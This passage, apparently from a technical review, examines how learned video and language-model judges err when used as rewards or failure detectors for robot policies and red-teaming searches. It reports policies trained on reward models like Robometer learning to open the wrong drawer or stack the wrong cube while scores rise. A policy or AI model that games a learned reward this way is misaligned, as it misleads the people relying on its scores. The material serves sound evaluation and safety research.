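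The researchers also followed several attacks as they ran. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat from the early steps to the late ones. The judges' scores did not rise consistently either, and the judges' accuracy fluctuated or stayed level. The researchers suggest that the attacks may be optimizing for noise in the judge's scores. Another possibility they raise is that an attack mainly stops the model from refusing, and that further steps after that do not make the reply more harmful.

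People rated only flagged replies, so the flat ratings mean that flags late in the attack were about as trustworthy as early ones. An attack could still produce more flags, and with them more harmful replies, at the same precision. The result looks more like the case in which a search gives every flagged output the same weight. It does not show the falling precision that the exponential tilt predicts for a search that favours regions with a high flag rate.

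#### Judges that agree and are wrong

A natural response to an unreliable judge is to ask several. The researchers measured agreement with a score based on entropy. If p is the share of judges that call a reply harmful, the score is

$$S=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The agreement score is 1 when all the judges agree and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one split scores only 0.19. The researchers averaged this score over the replies to each request and compared it with the judges' accuracy. High agreement did not reliably mean high accuracy, and for several requests the judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong.

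They then looked at replies on which all the other judges had been wrong. If judges made their errors independently, the remaining judge would do as well on these replies as on any others. Three of the judges were right about only 17% to 30% of these replies, compared with 51% to 59% overall. A majority vote would have confirmed most of these errors. The average of the judges' scores did not clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

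Robot judges may share errors for a simpler reason. A shadow that hides the rim of the plate hides it from every model that gets the same frames. These text experiments can't show how often that happens with video judges.

### Robot policies trained on video rewards

Luo and colleagues optimized the robot's policy instead of its surroundings. They trained policies on the scores of learned video models and used simulator state to record the outcomes separately. As a control, they trained policies with the simulator's measure of task completion as the reward, using the same starting policy, training method and number of rollouts. This separates the effect of the learned reward from the effect of training itself.

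In the drawer task, the robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further, the rollout counts as a *wrong-object failure*. A high score for such a rollout counts as a miss.

The main reward model, Robometer, takes eight frames and the instruction and outputs a probability of success. The other, RoboReward-8B, grades the rollout from 1 to 5. Each training run used 5,040 rollouts, and the researchers then tested the policies on 512 fixed starting conditions. They also tested three groups on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per group and no further training: the starting policy, three runs trained on Robometer, and three trained on task completion. The table gives the starting rates and the changes from them in percentage points.

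| Reward in training | Success, simulation | Wrong-object failures, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong-object failures, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +6.7 | +15.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +9.2 | +1.7 |

A developer who tracked only the success rate under Robometer would have thought training was going well, even though the robot also opened the wrong drawer much more often. All five Robometer runs increased wrong-object failures by at least 9.2 points, while none of the five task-completion control runs increased them by more than 4.1 points, which shows that the larger increase was avoidable.

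On the real arm, wrong-object failures were 14.2 percentage points more common after Robometer training than after training on task completion. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the researchers had chosen this comparison before the first trial. Each of the three Robometer policies also opened the wrong drawer more often than any policy trained on task completion. In 40 trials each, the Robometer policies did so 9, 11 and 9 times, compared with 3, 5 and 4 times for the others.

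Robometer's scores seem to depend on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction names. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to rollouts that opened the middle one. Its published training recipe, which ends an episode once the model's confidence in success is high enough, has the same weakness. On one set of drawer rollouts, the recipe's success test passed 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of actual successes.

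#### How the failures grew

Successes and wrong-object failures can rise together because most of the starting policy's rollouts are neither, make little progress and get low scores from Robometer. The starting policy's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all rollouts. Under the exponential tilt, weak optimization should therefore make both outcomes more common.

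The researchers traced this shift in a second study with a different starting policy. They compared 2,560 pairs of rollouts from the same starting conditions before and after training. An ordinary failure became a success in 302 pairs and a wrong-object failure in 189. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Most of the new wrong-object failures therefore occurred where the policy had already failed before training.

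Stronger optimization did reduce success. The researchers froze the policy's network and trained only a selector, which chose among 24 fixed sequences of the random noise that the policy turns into actions. In two runs that optimized Robometer's score with the GRPO algorithm, the average score rose from between 0.30 and 0.36 to nearly 0.8. Successes fell from 12 and 10 out of 64 to 4 in each run, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 and 14 to 54 and 53. The same 24 choices allowed much better behaviour, since selectors rewarded for task completion reached 54 and 58 successes.

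Strong optimization favours the rollouts that Robometer scores highest. In the second drawer study, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts, out of 20,992, were wrong-object failures.

The result was starker on a stacking task with a simpler reward, LIV, which measures how similar the final image is to the text of the instruction. In one run, a selector trained on the LIV score raised that score but reduced successes from 20 to 6 out of 64. A selector trained on task completion succeeded 63 times, but its LIV score fell.

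#### Tests of the tilt

The tilt uses only rollouts from the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues could make predictions before training, and the same comparison can be used to check a reward in advance. In the main stacking test, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy of almost the same red. The starting policy chose its cube by position, not colour, and Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second position, whichever cube it was. The researchers therefore predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase if the decoy was in the second position, but not if the two cubes were swapped.

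Training with the same reward model in each arrangement confirmed this. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% with the decoy in the second position, but fell from 18% to zero with the cubes swapped. In a third arrangement, with both near-red and blue decoys in training, they did not increase, as predicted.

The researchers ran a more quantitative test with the 24-sequence selectors. Across 26 combinations of task, reward and training method, the predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. The researchers set the strength of the tilt for each run to match the gain in reward that training had reached, so these weren't pure forecasts. The tilt then predicted which behaviours produced that gain. When the full network is trained, they treat the tilt only as a first approximation, because such training can also create behaviour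 the starting policy never showed.

All these results come from two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and the real arm attempted only the drawer task. They support using the tilt to predict which errors will grow, but give little indication of how common such errors are across robot tasks.

#### Rising reward without success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a simulated nut-assembly task, using the verdicts of a general-purpose vision-language model as the only reward. Over five training runs, the reward rose, but the policy never completed the task. The vision-language model often signaled success too early, sometimes when the robot had only picked up the object.

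Some of their tests on recorded demonstrations suggest how common this error can be. They cut three demonstrations of a robot putting a can in its place into clips, one ending at each time step. Of the clips that ended before the task was complete, the model called 26.1% successes. Many of these clips are nearly identical, so the figure depends heavily on how those three demonstrations unfolded.

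Policies trained on the same kind of verdict had some success on other simulated tasks. Training also worked on a real robot arm putting a lid on a pot, though the success rate was about 20% lower than with a better prompt. Early reports of success do less damage when the behaviour that triggers them also leads towards finishing the task.

A judge can also come to miss a larger share of a policy's failures when nobody optimizes against the judge. In a case Li and colleagues describe, a robot program improved without using the judge's verdicts. Among the remaining failures of a type they call "hovers", the judge accepted 50.0% as successes, up from 31.1%. More of these hovers were now below the rim of a tray, where the judge had accepted 148 of 160. The judge had not changed, but the program had stopped making many of the failures that were easy to spot. A judge's accuracy measured on an earlier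 policy may therefore not hold for a later one.

### What carries over to scenario search

The robot experiments measure how often a judge misses a failure, because that is the error a policy in training exploits. A scenario search instead exploits false alarms, where the judge marks a success as a failure. The rate at which Robometer accepts the wrong drawer therefore does not show how often it would reject the right one in bad light.

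Gumbsch and colleagues reworded the judge's instruction for the can task until the judge accepted none of the unfinished clips. With the original wording it had recognized every finished clip, but with the new one it rejected 31.2% of them. That is a good trade-off for training, where an occasional missing reward does less harm than a false one. It would be a bad one for a scenario search, where each rejected finished clip is a false alarm. A developer who reuses a judge from a training project to look for failures may inherit this trade-off.

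Language-model red teaming is closer in this respect, because false alarms are the errors that inflate its results. But an attack on a language model influences the judge mainly by changing the reply, whereas a robot search can also directly change what the judge sees. This could make video judges easier to fool. On the other hand, there is usually a definite answer to whether a bowl is on a plate, while people can disagree about whether a hedged reply is harmful. There is no good reason to expect a robot test to reproduce the near-chance accuracies in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

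The evidence for the tilt should transfer to scenario search better than the percentages, because the mathematics is the same whether the search chooses scenes or actions. The amount of optimization is also comparable, since 5,040 rollouts is well within the range of a scenario search.

A search like Zhao and colleagues' has less room to exploit its judge, however. It adjusts 25 numbers within fixed limits, whereas Luo and colleagues adjusted about 252 million parameters and could produce new behaviour. In the drawer task, the exploitable behaviour also made up 14% of the starting policy's rollouts, so training could find it easily. A kind of glare that appears in one scene in a thousand would be harder to find.

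Evidence that the camera affects a learned judge is limited. Li and colleagues cite a study that weighted a robot's training data by a vision-language model's estimates of progress. The weighting helped on four of seven real-robot tasks and hurt on two, and the researchers blamed the harm on a top-down camera that could not show progress properly. Each task had only ten trials, and the camera's position was not the result of a search.

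Existing methods would be enough for a direct test. A tester could run the same scenario search twice in simulation, scoring rollouts with a video judge the first time and with a check of the simulator's state the second. The state check would also record the true outcome of every rollout in both searches. The first search's precision in each round would show whether false alarms accumulate as the search continues. The second search would show how many real failures the tester could have found with the same number of rollouts.

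## Testing the judge before the search

Before the search, a tester can show the judge recordings of successful rollouts under varied conditions and count how often it reports a failure. This finds many of the same errors as comparing the judge with a state check over two full searches, which takes thousands of rollouts. Published accuracy figures help a tester choose which judge to test, but they come from other robots and cameras, and most combine false alarms and misses in a single number.

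### How accurate robot judges are

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them with real robots. Each model received the instruction and the recording and judged whether the robot had succeeded. About three quarters of the failures had happened naturally, and the rest were staged or constructed. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that a model judges correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 across the sources.

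Scores varied widely between the sources behind the average. Gemma-4-31B-it, the runner-up, scored 0.95 on a set of staged mistakes but only 0.58 on contact-rich assembly, in which a robot fits parts into a board. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly, and the average there was 0.52. After looking through some of the errors, Navasardyan and colleagues had the impression that the models do well when the outcome can be judged from which object moved, and badly when it depends on whether a peg is fully seated or the gripper has closed on anything. They did not label every recording this way. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797, but its assembly score was still low, rising from 0.567 to 0.591. Putting a bowl on a plate falls between the easy and the hard cases. Both objects are large, but a bowl just behind the plate can look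 much like one resting on the plate's rim.

Balanced accuracy says little about the precision of findings. In terms of the detection rate t and the false-alarm rate f, it is

$$\frac{t+(1-f)}{2}$$

A judge that catches 60% of failures (t) and wrongly flags 6% of successes (f) has a balanced accuracy of 0.77, and so does one that catches 94% and wrongly flags 40%. If the policy fails in 5% of rollouts, 34% of the rollouts the first judge flags are real failures, compared with 11% for the second. A tester therefore needs to know both t and f, not just the balanced accuracy.

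Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained Guardian, a model with 8 billion parameters, on nearly 31,000 examples, about half of them generated failures. It compares images from before and after each step of a task. On four test sets it recognized 91% of the successful steps and 76% of the failed ones, so its false-alarm rate was 9%. Their paper describes this rate as low, which is true for a robot that simply tries again after a reported failure. But in a search over 1,000 rollouts with 50 real failures, the same rates would give 38 real findings and about 86 false alarms, a precision of 31%.

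Guardian's detection rate also depends on the kind of failure. It detected 96% of the failures in which nothing had changed, but only 61% of those in which the robot moved the right object and left it in the wrong place or state, such as a bowl that misses the plate. At that 61% rate, precision in the same search would drop to 26%.

Pacaud and colleagues had people read the model's written reasoning for 300 examples from three real-robot test sets. Depending on the set, between 68% and 93% of the wrong verdicts began with a wrong description of the images, and the rest came from faulty reasoning about a correct description. If other judges fail in the same way, a search that changes the lighting and the camera affects the image description step, where most of their errors start.

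#### Familiar and unfamiliar robots

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) measured how accurate a judge remains in new surroundings. The judge, also called RoboJev, is an open model with 27 billion parameters that outputs a probability of success. It was trained on 52,598 recordings. The familiar robot in the table is the SO-101, a type of arm that appeared in the training data, although the 268 test recordings did not. The other 459 recordings come from combinations of laboratory, robot and camera that were held out of the model's robot training. The table reports balanced accuracy.

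| Judge | Main-camera frames | Familiar robot | Unfamiliar robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The general model it started from | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

Robot training added seven points on the familiar robot and nothing elsewhere. The other three judges also did worse on the second set, so part of the drop must come from harder recordings. The comparison between judges is uneven because the last two received fewer frames. One of the eight combinations supplied 218 of the 459 recordings, so the second column depends heavily on it.

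The recordings of the familiar robot come from ArmnetBench, a collection of policy trials that FailBench also uses. The best of FailBench's 13 models scored 0.78 on it, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 93.3%. Newer models may well be better, but the choice of trials probably matters too. Navasardyan and colleagues kept only the trials of the most successful policy. Its failures are likely to be less obvious, and anyone testing a good policy faces the same difficulty.

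Chen also had one person label 200 videos that hobbyists and researchers had shared online. The person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded in 65 of them, and Chen left these out of the accuracy figures. RoboJev correctly judged 93.3% of the remaining 135. A scenario search can darken the scene or move the camera, so it can produce many unclear videos, which the 93.3% figure does not cover.

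Judges that give a grade also vary in accuracy from scene to scene. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on grading 2,831 recordings on a scale from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). GPT-5 was off by an average of 0.28 grades in one group of recordings and 1.37 in another. These averages ignore the direction of each error, so they do not show whether GPT-5 was too strict or too lenient.

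Training a model specifically to detect failures does not guarantee a better judge either. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five specialist failure detectors with the general models they were trained from. All five scored lower on average than their starting models, though two of the differences were tiny. One of the five, Guardian, beat its starting model on the two data sources its own developers had made, but on the other eleven it scored 0.596, against 0.639 for the general model.

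### Errors towards success and towards failure

Most of FailBench's evidence on the direction of error comes from Gemma-4-31B-it, whose written reasoning the researchers could read. The model tended to report success when a video was ambiguous. In one case, its reasoning left open whether a toy was in the drawer or just at the opening, but it still reported success. After a failed stacking attempt, its reasoning ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." The researchers read these traces without a fixed protocol, and they assume rather than show that other models behave the same way.

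A judge with this tendency would produce few false alarms in dark scenes. A search that maximizes the judge's failure score would avoid those scenes and miss real failures there. Unlike false findings, these missed failures would leave no sign in the results.

Some specialist detectors lean the other way, towards reporting failure. RoboFAC-7B flagged all 30 failures in one FailBench source, but also 28 of the 30 successes. Its developers reported 80.6% accuracy, but 79.7% of their test recordings were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored almost as well. Navasardyan and colleagues say the same of ViFailback-8B, another specialist, but it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83 on one source, so it cannot be ignoring the video on every source.

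RoboReward-8B, the grading model that Lee and colleagues trained, can miss failures in one setting and flag successes as failures in another. In FailBench it caught none of 30 scripted kitchen failures. Across the whole benchmark, though, it and RoboFAC-7B both misjudged 54% of the recordings that at least one of them got wrong. RoboFAC-7B is wrong about nearly every success and hardly any failure, so RoboReward-8B must have flagged roughly half of the successes or more as failures.

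RoboJev often reports too low a probability of success on unfamiliar robots. Chen found that the average gap between the reported probabilities and the observed success rates was 0.032 on the familiar robot and 0.148 on the others. A threshold that works well in one setting can therefore produce many more false alarms in another, even if the judge still ranks successes above failures.

Several judges can correct each other only if they make different mistakes. Across all pairs of models in FailBench, both models were wrong on an average of 28% of the recordings that either got wrong. This overlap is low partly because some models err towards success and others towards failure, and two such models can hardly make the same mistake. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost.

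### The wording of the instruction

Before testing a judge, the tester has to choose a prompt. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reworded only the instructions for 2,390 robot recordings, 21,673 times. They used other language models to filter out rewordings that changed the meaning. In a check of 210 rewordings, the filter caught 24 of the 25 that people considered different in meaning.

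The models graded each recording from 1 to 5. Jeung and colleagues counted how often the same recording received a failing grade (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing grade (4 or 5) under another. The table shows the share of recordings with contradictory grades.

| Judge | Synonyms | Changed sentence structure | Action reworded as goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
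| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |

The 15.3% for GPT-5.1 matches the figure Li and colleagues cite and is the lowest of the model's three results. The last kind of change would, for example, replace "put the bowl on the plate" with "the bowl should be on the plate". A recording counts toward these shares if the verdict differs for any of its roughly nine wordings. A single rewording changes the verdict less often, about 10% of the time for GPT-5.1 in the last column. RoboReward-8B is the most consistent of the four, but its training data came from the same collections as the test recordings.

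A judge's stability seems to matter when someone uses it to select the top-scoring recording. Jeung and colleagues had each model pick the best of 20 attempts at the same task. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same average grading error, 0.97, but Claude picked better attempts. Its picks had an average true grade of 3.98, compared with 3.22 for Gemini's and 3.16 for a random choice. Across 11 models, those that contradicted themselves more often generally picked worse attempts, although this comparison doesn't establish that the contradictions were the cause.

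Averaging the grades over several wordings reduced the contradictions without removing them, and each extra wording requires another call to the judge. The tester should measure false alarms with the exact prompt that the search will use. Trying ten prompts and keeping the one with the fewest false alarms brings back the optimizer's curse, because the chosen prompt's false-alarm rate will look lower than it is. The tester can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of rollouts and measuring its false alarms on another. Chen did not test RoboJev with reworded instructions.

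### A test with known successes

The test checks how lighting, camera and other visual conditions affect the judge's verdict when the robot is known to have done the task. This is possible in simulation because a program can render the same recorded motion many times under different conditions.

1. Record the policy in ordinary scenes and keep the rollouts that pass the state check. A person watches each one from a clear view and removes any doubtful cases.
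2. Replay the saved positions and draw each rollout again with different lighting, camera poses and textures, and with objects that partly block the view. Cover the full range that the search may use.
3. Give every clip to the judge in the same form as in the search, with the same prompt, number of frames and image size.
4. Count the false alarms separately for each group of conditions, and compare them with the judge's verdicts on the same rollouts in neutral light.

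If the task has no state check, the outcome has to come from a person's label. One label holds for every version of the same motion, so two hundred labelled rollouts can give thousands of clips with known outcomes.

The third step matters because small changes in the input can change a judge's accuracy considerably. On unfamiliar robots, RoboJev's AUROC was 0.890 with ten frames but 0.776 with only the last. Pacaud and colleagues found that Guardian's accuracy on robot actions rose from 74% to 83% when it received several camera views as separate images instead of one combined picture.

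Every group uses the same rollouts, so if the judge flags 2% of them in neutral light and 30% under a low lamp, the difference cannot come from clumsier motion. The count should also include clips in which the lamp or camera completely hides the result, because the robot did the task and a real search would still record the judge's report as a finding.

Some conditions do not fit this scheme. Moving the bowl changes the path the arm must take, so testing other object positions requires new rollouts. An object that blocks the view must stand where the recorded arm never passes, or the clip will show the arm moving through it. The policy may also behave differently in poor light, hesitating or approaching from another side, which may also affect the judge's verdicts. If a state check exists, the tester can cover this by adding a sample of the policy's successes under the altered conditions.

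A judge that always outputs "success" would get a perfect score on this test, so the tester needs known failures too. Lee and colleagues create them with little effort by keeping the video of a success and changing the instruction. A robot that put a pepper in a pot, for example, has failed at "place pepper in the shelf". Pacaud and colleagues also replace the final image with the first one, so that nothing appears to have happened. But a detector may learn to recognize such constructed failures. Guardian scored 0.85 on failures its developers constructed, but only 0.57 on natural ones from RoboArena, a set of real-robot trials. Natural failures of the policy under test are therefore a better measure of the detection rate, and the tester can redraw them in the same way.

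### How many clips the test needs

Suppose the judge raises no false alarm on n independent clips. If its true false-alarm rate were f, the chance of this would be (1 − f) to the power n. The highest rate still compatible with the result at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred clean clips therefore leave an upper bound of about 3%, and 300 leave about 1%.

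These bounds apply to the mix of scenarios the clips came from. If a group makes up 1% of scenarios, 300 random clips will contain about three from that group. If all three are clean, the upper bound on the group's false-alarm rate is 63%, which does not rule out the 60% rate in the glare example. To get 100 clips from this group, the tester would need to draw about 10,000 at random, or just 100 by sampling the group directly.

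The number of groups grows quickly when conditions are combined. If light, occlusion, camera and texture each have five settings, there are 625 combinations. Testing one condition at a time needs only 20 groups, but it would miss a shadow that misleads the judge only when the camera is low. As a compromise, the tester can choose 25 combinations in which every setting of one condition is paired exactly once with every setting of each other condition. Any judge error that requires only two particular settings will then appear in one of the 25 combinations.

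Testing 25 scenes also makes it more likely that at least one will look clean by chance. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the tester can allow each scene a 0.2% risk, which raises the upper bound for 100 clean clips to about 6%. With 200 clean clips per scene, the bound falls back to about 3%. Two hundred rollouts, each drawn in 25 scenes and once in neutral light, make 5,200 clips. Saurabh and colleagues measured three cents and seven seconds per assessment, so judging these clips one at a time would cost about $156 and take ten hours. RoboJev needs about a quarter of a second per recording on one high-end graphics processor, so it would take about 22 minutes and use about a dollar of computing time, plus the cost of drawing and preparing the videos.

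Recording only a few rollouts and drawing each many times within the same group saves effort, but the judge may repeat its errors across versions of the same rollout. If one rollout ends with the arm in front of the plate, for example, the judge may flag every version of it. Ten rollouts drawn 30 times each give 300 clips, but if the errors on versions of the same rollout have a correlation of 0.2, those clips carry about as much information as 44 independent ones. The design with 200 rollouts avoids this problem because each rollout appears only once per scene.

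Testing settings in pairs can miss errors that depend on three or more. The misleading shadow in the bowl example appears only when the lamp is weak and sits low on the left, and the plate is in the right place. A tester can also run the search algorithm on the known successes, letting it change only how the scene looks. Because the motion stays fixed and the robot has done the task, every failure it reports is a false alarm. A tester with a limited budget can search for bad combinations this way first, then measure their false-alarm rates with fresh rollouts. The search's own hit rate would be misleading because the algorithm picked those scenes for their high scores.

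### Predicting which errors a search will favour

A list of false-alarm rates does not yet show which groups will attract a search. Luo and colleagues propose a check for the corresponding problem in policy training, where the worry is that a robot will learn to act on the wrong object. It has four steps:

1. Run the untrained policy once on the starting conditions of the evaluation.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
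3. Score all the rollouts with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the rollouts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

The comparison for wrong-object failures depends on which rollouts they could replace. In the drawer task, they could replace any other rollout, so the comparison is with the average of all rollouts. In the stacking task, they mostly replace correct stacks, so the comparison is with successes.

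The check needed 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Luo and colleagues applied it in nine studies, and it was right in all of them. In the five where it predicted growth, training on the learned reward produced 5 to 69 percentage points more wrong-object failures than training on the true outcome. In the other four there was no difference. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training and two afterwards. Guessing would get seven out of seven right less than 1% of the time, but the studies share two tasks and mostly the same reward model, so the seven results are not independent.

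Across a set of smaller drawer experiments, the gap between the average score of wrong-object failures and the overall average score had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured change. The usual accuracy measure, the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures, had a correlation of only 0.10. How well a reward model separates these two outcomes seems to matter less than how both compare with everything else the policy does.

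For scenario search, the matching test compares the judge's average failure score on *successful* rollouts in each group with its average over all scenarios. This version is an inference from the same mathematics, and Luo and colleagues did not test it. The first average is computed from the known successes, while the second needs no labels, only the judge's scores from running the policy in randomly drawn scenarios.

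With pass-or-fail verdicts, a group's average score on successes is its false-alarm rate, f. As long as the judge flags failures at least as often as successes, the group's overall flag rate is at least f. So if f exceeds the average score over all scenarios, the group scores above average, and a search that follows the exponential tilt will at first sample it more often, however well the policy does there. In the glare example, the false-alarm rate of 60% is far above the overall average of 6.4%, so glare fails the check and the other two groups, at 2%, pass.

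A group that passes can still grow, because real failures may raise its score, but this does little harm if most of its findings are real. The check applies only to the early part of a search. Later, only the highest-scoring groups still grow, so the tester should compare each group's false-alarm rate with the flag rate where the policy is known to fail most.

Measurement error matters most for groups whose false-alarm rate is close to the overall average, which is 6.4% in the example. Four false alarms in 200 clips give an estimate of 2% and a 95% upper bound of about 4.5%, well below that average. But the average can change when the policy changes. If retraining removed every real failure, the average would fall to 2.6%, and a group with a false-alarm rate of 4% would go from below average to above it, even though the judge had not changed. The false-alarm rates measured on known successes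 remain useful as long as the new policy moves in much the same way, but the tester has to measure the average again for each new version.

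## Search designs that reward fewer false alarms

Once a tester knows which lighting and camera angles lead a judge to report failures that did not happen, the tester can change the search to score those conditions lower. The most direct way is to exclude them from the search.

### Limits on the scene

In the bowl example, the tester would exclude lamp positions that cast glare on the plate. The awkward placements would then have the highest flag rate, and the search would move towards them. But the search would also miss real failures that happen in glare, which a robot working beside a window will encounter. The tester can also easily exclude too much. The misleading shadow appears only when the lamp is weak, low and on the left, so excluding that combination loses far fewer scenes than excluding all low lamps. These limits only prevent errors that the tester has already found.

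Wide limits also have a drawback. When Zhao and colleagues sampled uniformly over the full permitted range, they found no scenes with both a success and a failure for their weakest policy, and on average only 29 and 179 such scenes out of 800 for the other two. The policies failed so consistently in the remaining scenes that those scenes revealed little about where each policy's weaknesses begin.

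A tester can also make the whole scene easier for the judge to interpret. Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026), in *RMTL*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a cube, using a vision-language model's scores as the reward. They made the cube bright red, gave the table a wooden surface, turned the background grey and adjusted the lighting for contrast. None of this changed the physics or the definition of success. They used the same rendering in every run, so their results don't show how much these changes helped. In a scenario search, such changes would also make the scene easier for the policy, unless the judge gets its own images.

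### A separate camera and lamp for the judge

A simulator can render the same rollout twice. The policy first acts on images rendered with the lamp and camera settings that the search chose. The simulator then replays the saved positions with a fixed lamp and camera, and the judge sees only these images. Because this neutral re-rendering happens before the search receives a score, glare can no longer raise the score by causing judge errors. The main advantage over forbidding glare is that the search can still find cases where glare makes the policy fail.

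Luo and colleagues tested a similar repair in robot training. To stop the video reward model Robometer from rewarding wrong-object rollouts, they copied the simulator's state after each rollout, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and re-rendered the frames for the same model to score. In the stacking arrangement where training on the original frames had made wrong-object stacks much more common, three runs on the new frames ended with no such stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures were 8.3 percentage points lower than after ordinary Robometer training. On the real arm, they were 13.3 ± 10 points lower, and the success rate was the same.

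That experiment moved objects rather than lamps, and the errors it removed were misses. But it shows that changing the images a judge sees can prevent an exploit without retraining the judge.

Judging under a steady lamp takes one more rendering pass per rollout, and it doesn't remove errors that depend on the positions of the arm and objects. The arm can still come to rest between the judge's camera and the plate, and a search that moves objects can still find a fixed camera's blind spots. On a real robot, the tester can mount a second camera, but the same lamp lights both views.

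### Several viewpoints

More cameras reduce the chance that something blocks the judge's view. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) compares single-view and multi-view versions of an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 180 real rollouts of stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. The rollouts were split evenly among successes, partial successes and failures. The multi-view version judged 92.8% correctly, and the single-view version 83.9%. GPT-5 also scored 83.9%, and it often mistook near misses for successes.

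The gain is smaller when a program just averages the scores from separate cameras. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) reports a test of this on three real tasks, with a fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist. The rank correlation between predicted and actual progress, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.85 for either camera alone and 0.87 for their average. Ateş and colleagues averaged six fixed views and found that the scores for a single moment differed substantially between views. The average was steadier over a rollout than the scores from any one camera, but training failed even with all six views when the prompt was a single description of the whole task.

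A tester who uses several camera views has to decide what to do when they disagree. If only one view out of six shows the bowl off the plate, that camera may be the only one with a clear line of sight, or the only one with a bad angle. Requiring every view to show a failure prevents a false alarm in the second case but misses a real failure in the first. Giving the judge all the images at once at least lets it compare them. Both methods can still produce false alarms when the search controls the lighting, because the same misleading shadow can appear in all six views.

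### A state check inside the score

A complete state check makes the judge unnecessary, but even an incomplete one can be used to reject the judge's verdict in the clearest cases. For example, the program could ignore a reported failure if the bowl rests on the plate within 3 cm of the plate's centre and the gripper has let go.

Suppose this check recognizes 90% of the successes in glare and wrongly passes 2% of the real failures, and that its errors are independent of the judge's. The false-alarm rate in glare then falls from 60% to 6%, while the detection rate falls only from 80% to 78%. As a result, the flag rate drops from 61% to about 10% in glare but only from 41% to about 39% for the awkward placements, so the search now favors the awkward placements.

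The check has to test something that settles whether the robot succeeded. Luo and colleagues tried a simple rule that set the reward to zero whenever the robot moved an object the instruction had not named. The rule failed in the drawer task because successful rollouts also nudge the neighbouring drawers, so they lost their reward. In a scenario search, a position check would cause a similar problem for the instruction "set the bowl down gently". A bowl that landed hard in the middle of the plate would pass, and the check would overrule the judge's correct verdict of failure. Someone also has to write these checks for each task, which is the work the judge was meant to save.

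### Several judges in one score

For open-ended tasks with no useful check, an obvious approach is to combine the verdicts of more than one judge. The *mean* score is the share of judges that report a failure. A *majority* rule counts a failure if more than half of the judges report one, and the *minimum* counts a failure only if every judge does.

If three judges each flag 60% of the successes in glare and err independently, all three flag the same success only 22% of the time (0.6³). But suppose half of these successes contain a shadow that makes all three judges flag them, and each judge independently flags 20% of the other half. Each judge still has a false-alarm rate of 60%, but all three now flag the same success about 50% of the time. Requiring unanimity then lowers the false-alarm rate by 10 percentage points instead of the 38 expected under independence, so the shared shadow removes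 three quarters of the gain.

The table shows the average score for each group of scenes. As before, each judge detects 80% of real failures and flags 2% of successes outside glare. The judges miss real failures independently of one another.

| Scoring rule | Glare, independent errors | Glare, shared shadow | Awkward placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 61% | 61% | 41% |
| Mean of three | 61% | 61% | 41% |
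| Majority of three | 66% | 57% | 45% |
| Minimum of three | 23% | 50% | 26% |

Averaging makes each scene's score less noisy, but a region where every judge has a 61% flag rate still averages 61%. The majority rule makes independent errors worse, because each judge is wrong about more than half of the successes in glare. Only the minimum ranks the awkward placements first, and it does so narrowly and only if the errors are independent. With the shared shadow, the minimum scores glare about twice as high as the awkward placements. That ratio is larger than with one judge because three judges rarely all catch the same real failure. If they also missed the same failures, the awkward placements would score 40%, which is still too low to rank first.

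The shadow in this example gives any two judges' errors in glare a correlation of 0.67. Measured correlations on text tasks are lower. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers classify pairs of sentences, and found an average correlation of 0.39. At that level, the minimum of three judges would still raise a false alarm on about 40% of the successes in glare, so about half the expected gain would be lost. Kohli converts the correlation ρ among k judges into a number of independent votes:

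$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

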